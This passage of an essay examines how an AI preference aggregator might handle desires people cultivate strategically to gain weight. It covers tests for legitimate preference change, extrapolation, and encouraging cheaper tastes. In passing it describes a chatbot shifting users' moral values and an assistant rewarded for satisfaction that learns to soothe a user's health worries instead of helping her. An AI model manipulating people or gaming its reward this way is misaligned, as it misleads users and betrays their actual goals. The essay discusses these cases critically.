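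Ines may have forgotten her plan by the time of the reading, and a system that searched memories for strategic plans would give people a reason to forget them. It would be hardest on people who are honest with themselves. Someone who told herself from the start that she had always been an artist would do better than Ines, who knew she was following a plan.

Sometimes a person's desire was cultivated strategically by someone else. Parents might raise a daughter to love the violin because the city's aggregator gives music rooms to whoever wants them most. If the system discounts her desire, she loses out because of a plan she knew nothing about, which Cohen would call bad luck. If it doesn't, parents and movements can avoid the discount by shaping other people's desires.

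AI may make this much easier. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short, natural conversations with a persuasive chatbot caused lasting shifts in people's moral values in a chosen direction. The experiment pushed some people towards stricter moral judgements and others towards more lenient ones. It didn't test desires for rooms or woods, but if a campaign could shift desires in the same way, it could strengthen thousands of them without any of its followers thinking strategically.

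### Would tests for legitimate change catch Ines?

Several researchers have proposed tests to tell legitimate preference changes from illegitimate ones. They were mostly worried about AI systems manipulating people, and what Ines did tends to pass their tests.

Franklin and colleagues describe the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that hidden influence is wrong because people can't understand why they have the resulting preference. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. It would rule out a campaign that used chatbots to influence people secretly, but it would allow Ines's change, because she chose it and understood it completely.

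*Who's in Charge?* (2026) sets out criteria for deciding whether a conversation with an AI has distorted someone's values. It counts a change as genuine moral learning if the person reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. If an AI assistant had helped Ines come to love painting, she could meet all three conditions.

Kanwal and Tran would require that a person, looking back with their final preferences, still endorse how things went. The later Ines loves painting and is glad of her year. They would also limit conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values. Ines may do better on this second test than before, since choir and chess no longer compete with painting.

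Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser has to decide whether to hold a user to the values they started with or follow the ones they have now, so it must tell a real revision from a passing lapse. Lang thinks it should reason with the user and point out discrepancies. It could ask Ines whether she wants to paint or to beat Tomas. She could safely tell a private adviser the truth, but telling the aggregator might lose her the studio.

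These tests all assess whether a change is good or authentic for the person who changes, but Tomas's complaint is about what her change did to him. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which an AI's policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. A designer could extend this test to other people and give Tomas a veto, but Tomas could then also veto giving the studio to someone who had innocently come to need it more. Kanwal and Tran object even to the one-person version, because doing nothing always passes and would often be the only policy that did.

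### Asking what people would want on reflection

Extrapolation means counting what people would want if they knew and understood more. This might remove strategic desires without anyone having to look for them. In Arbital's example, a person wants to outlaw green shoes and believes their motive is kindness. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind.

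Similarly, with perfect self-knowledge, Ines might see that what she calls a love of painting is mostly a wish to win. She might also learn that the choir had made her happier than the studio ever will. Her desire could then fall back to 6 or lower.

The woman who loves the wood, by contrast, could easily stand by her decision to strengthen her desire to save the trees. Better information might only confirm that this was the best way to save them, and if her deepest values favour the wood, she has no reason on reflection to regret it.

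Extrapolation could even create strategic desires in people who never had any. Arbital's idealised people have better self-control or a greater ability to modify themselves. An idealised Tomas would understand the aggregator's rule, know that he could keep the studio by wanting it at 10, and be able to make himself want it that much. The idealised versions of everyone else would be able to do the same, so they would compete to strengthen their desires inside the AI's model, even though most people could never do this in life.

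Arbital describes a way to handle a similar problem. In one version of the proposal, the AI's funders and builders can approve or reject the result of extrapolating everyone. If an extrapolated person worries about this check, the AI deletes the worry and continues the extrapolation. Designers could delete thoughts about the aggregator's rule in the same way, which would stop the idealised Tomas from preparing for it. But it wouldn't undo Ines's year, because her love of painting no longer depends on thinking about the rule. To remove that love, the AI would have to work out how the earlier Ines would have developed without the rule, which again means estimating a year that never happened.

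### Announcing that cultivated desires will not count

The designers could try to prevent the problem by promising that the system will ignore any desire people cultivate in order to gain weight. As we have seen, a rule of helping the worst off first runs into the Samaritan's dilemma here. An aggregator that maximises total welfare also has an incentive to break the promise, but how strongly it should resist depends on what Ines has cultivated.

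In the table, one person gets the whole studio, and Tomas is at 7 with it and 0 without it. The table omits the cost of Ines's year. Keeping the promise means giving the studio to Tomas.

| What Ines has cultivated | Total if the aggregator keeps its promise | Total if it breaks its promise | Total if she had never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (9 with the studio, 0 without) | 7 | 9 | 7 |
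| Misery (6 with the studio, −3 without) | 4 | 6 | 7 |

If Ines has learned to enjoy painting more, total welfare is 2 lower when the aggregator keeps its promise. Deterring the next person wouldn't help either, because total welfare rises whenever someone does what Ines did and the effort lowers their welfare by less than 2. A welfare maximiser therefore has no reason to keep this promise, and Ines can work that out before she starts.

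Misery is different, because the aggregator would prefer that nobody cultivated it. If it always gives in, each case produces a total of 6. If it always refuses, the total is 7 when the refusal deters someone and 4 when it doesn't. So if *d* is the fraction it deters, refusing is better when

7d + 4(1 − d) > 6,

which means it has to deter more than two thirds of the people who would otherwise make themselves miserable. An aggregator that cared about its reputation might then keep its word.

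It would also have to identify them correctly. Suppose each of the 1,000 miserable people in the city is competing with someone like Tomas. Even if the announcement deterred all 100 strategists, that would save only 100 units of welfare. The detector would still flag 90 of the other 900, who can't be deterred because they never planned anything. Refusing those 90 would lose 2 units each, or 180 in total, so the policy would do more harm than good.

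### Teaching people to want cheaper things

The aggregator could encourage people to form less expensive desires instead of discounting expensive ones. Otterholt, in *The Taste Approach*, complains that philosophers spent thirty years debating whether society should pay for expensive tastes without considering whether it should help people acquire less expensive ones. The paper expresses welfare as W = I/C, where *I* is a person's income and *C* is the cost of their tastes. Governments usually try to increase welfare by raising *I*, but they could also lower *C*.

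Otterholt's example is Dave, who stops wanting gold and comes to want silver. Suppose he has 100 to spend, gold costs 50 a piece, and silver costs 5. He can now buy twenty pieces of what he wants instead of two. But he is better off only if a piece of silver now satisfies him more than a tenth as much as a piece of gold used to, so we still need a common scale to compare his satisfaction before and after the change.

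To show how this could go wrong, Otterholt describes a horseman who trained his best horse to stop eating. The horse died while he was teaching it to do without water. Otterholt therefore proposes that people should consent before a government changes their tastes, and that the new tastes should also be good for them on other plausible accounts of welfare, such as how happy they feel. Openly informing people about the benefits of simple living wouldn't need prior consent if they knew what was going on and could think it over. But Otterholt also suggests that in an emergency, perhaps including global warming and extreme inequality, governments might weigh these safeguards against the benefits.

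The building could offer Ines lessons in sketching, which she can do at her kitchen table. But if she became easier to please, a levelling rule would give her fewer hours, and the hospital mural would take much longer. This gives her a reason to refuse anything that makes her easier to please. Residents who accepted such help would lose hours to those who refused it, unless the designers also fixed everyone's share of the hours.

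Steering tastes also gives the aggregator an easy way to look successful. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Training rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, and the assistant learns that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. An aggregator that could influence tastes might similarly teach people who have very little to stop minding that.

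### Judging desires instead of serving them

Designers built the aggregator to act on what people want. If it discounts desires because of how they were formed, somebody has to decide which desires deserve to count, and the aggregator starts to judge the people it serves. Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on that judgement by telling different stories about examples with the same mathematical structure. The same influence can look like manipulation in one story and welcome help in another.

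Counting every desire at full strength is also a choice, and it favours people like Ines over people like Tomas. But looking into motives affects many people besides the strategists. The believer and the man in love would also have to let a machine search their memories to show that they were sincere. People might avoid changing at all, or avoid learning how the system worked, in case either later counted against them.

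Designers could avoid most of this by looking only at organised campaigns, which leave evidence outside anyone's mind, such as payments, instructions to a chatbot or meetings timed to end just before a reading. They could fine the organisers and still count the followers' desires at full strength, so that nobody would lose influence because of a plan they knew nothing about. This would miss Ines, who worked alone, but under the sum rule a person acting alone has little effect on the result for a whole town.
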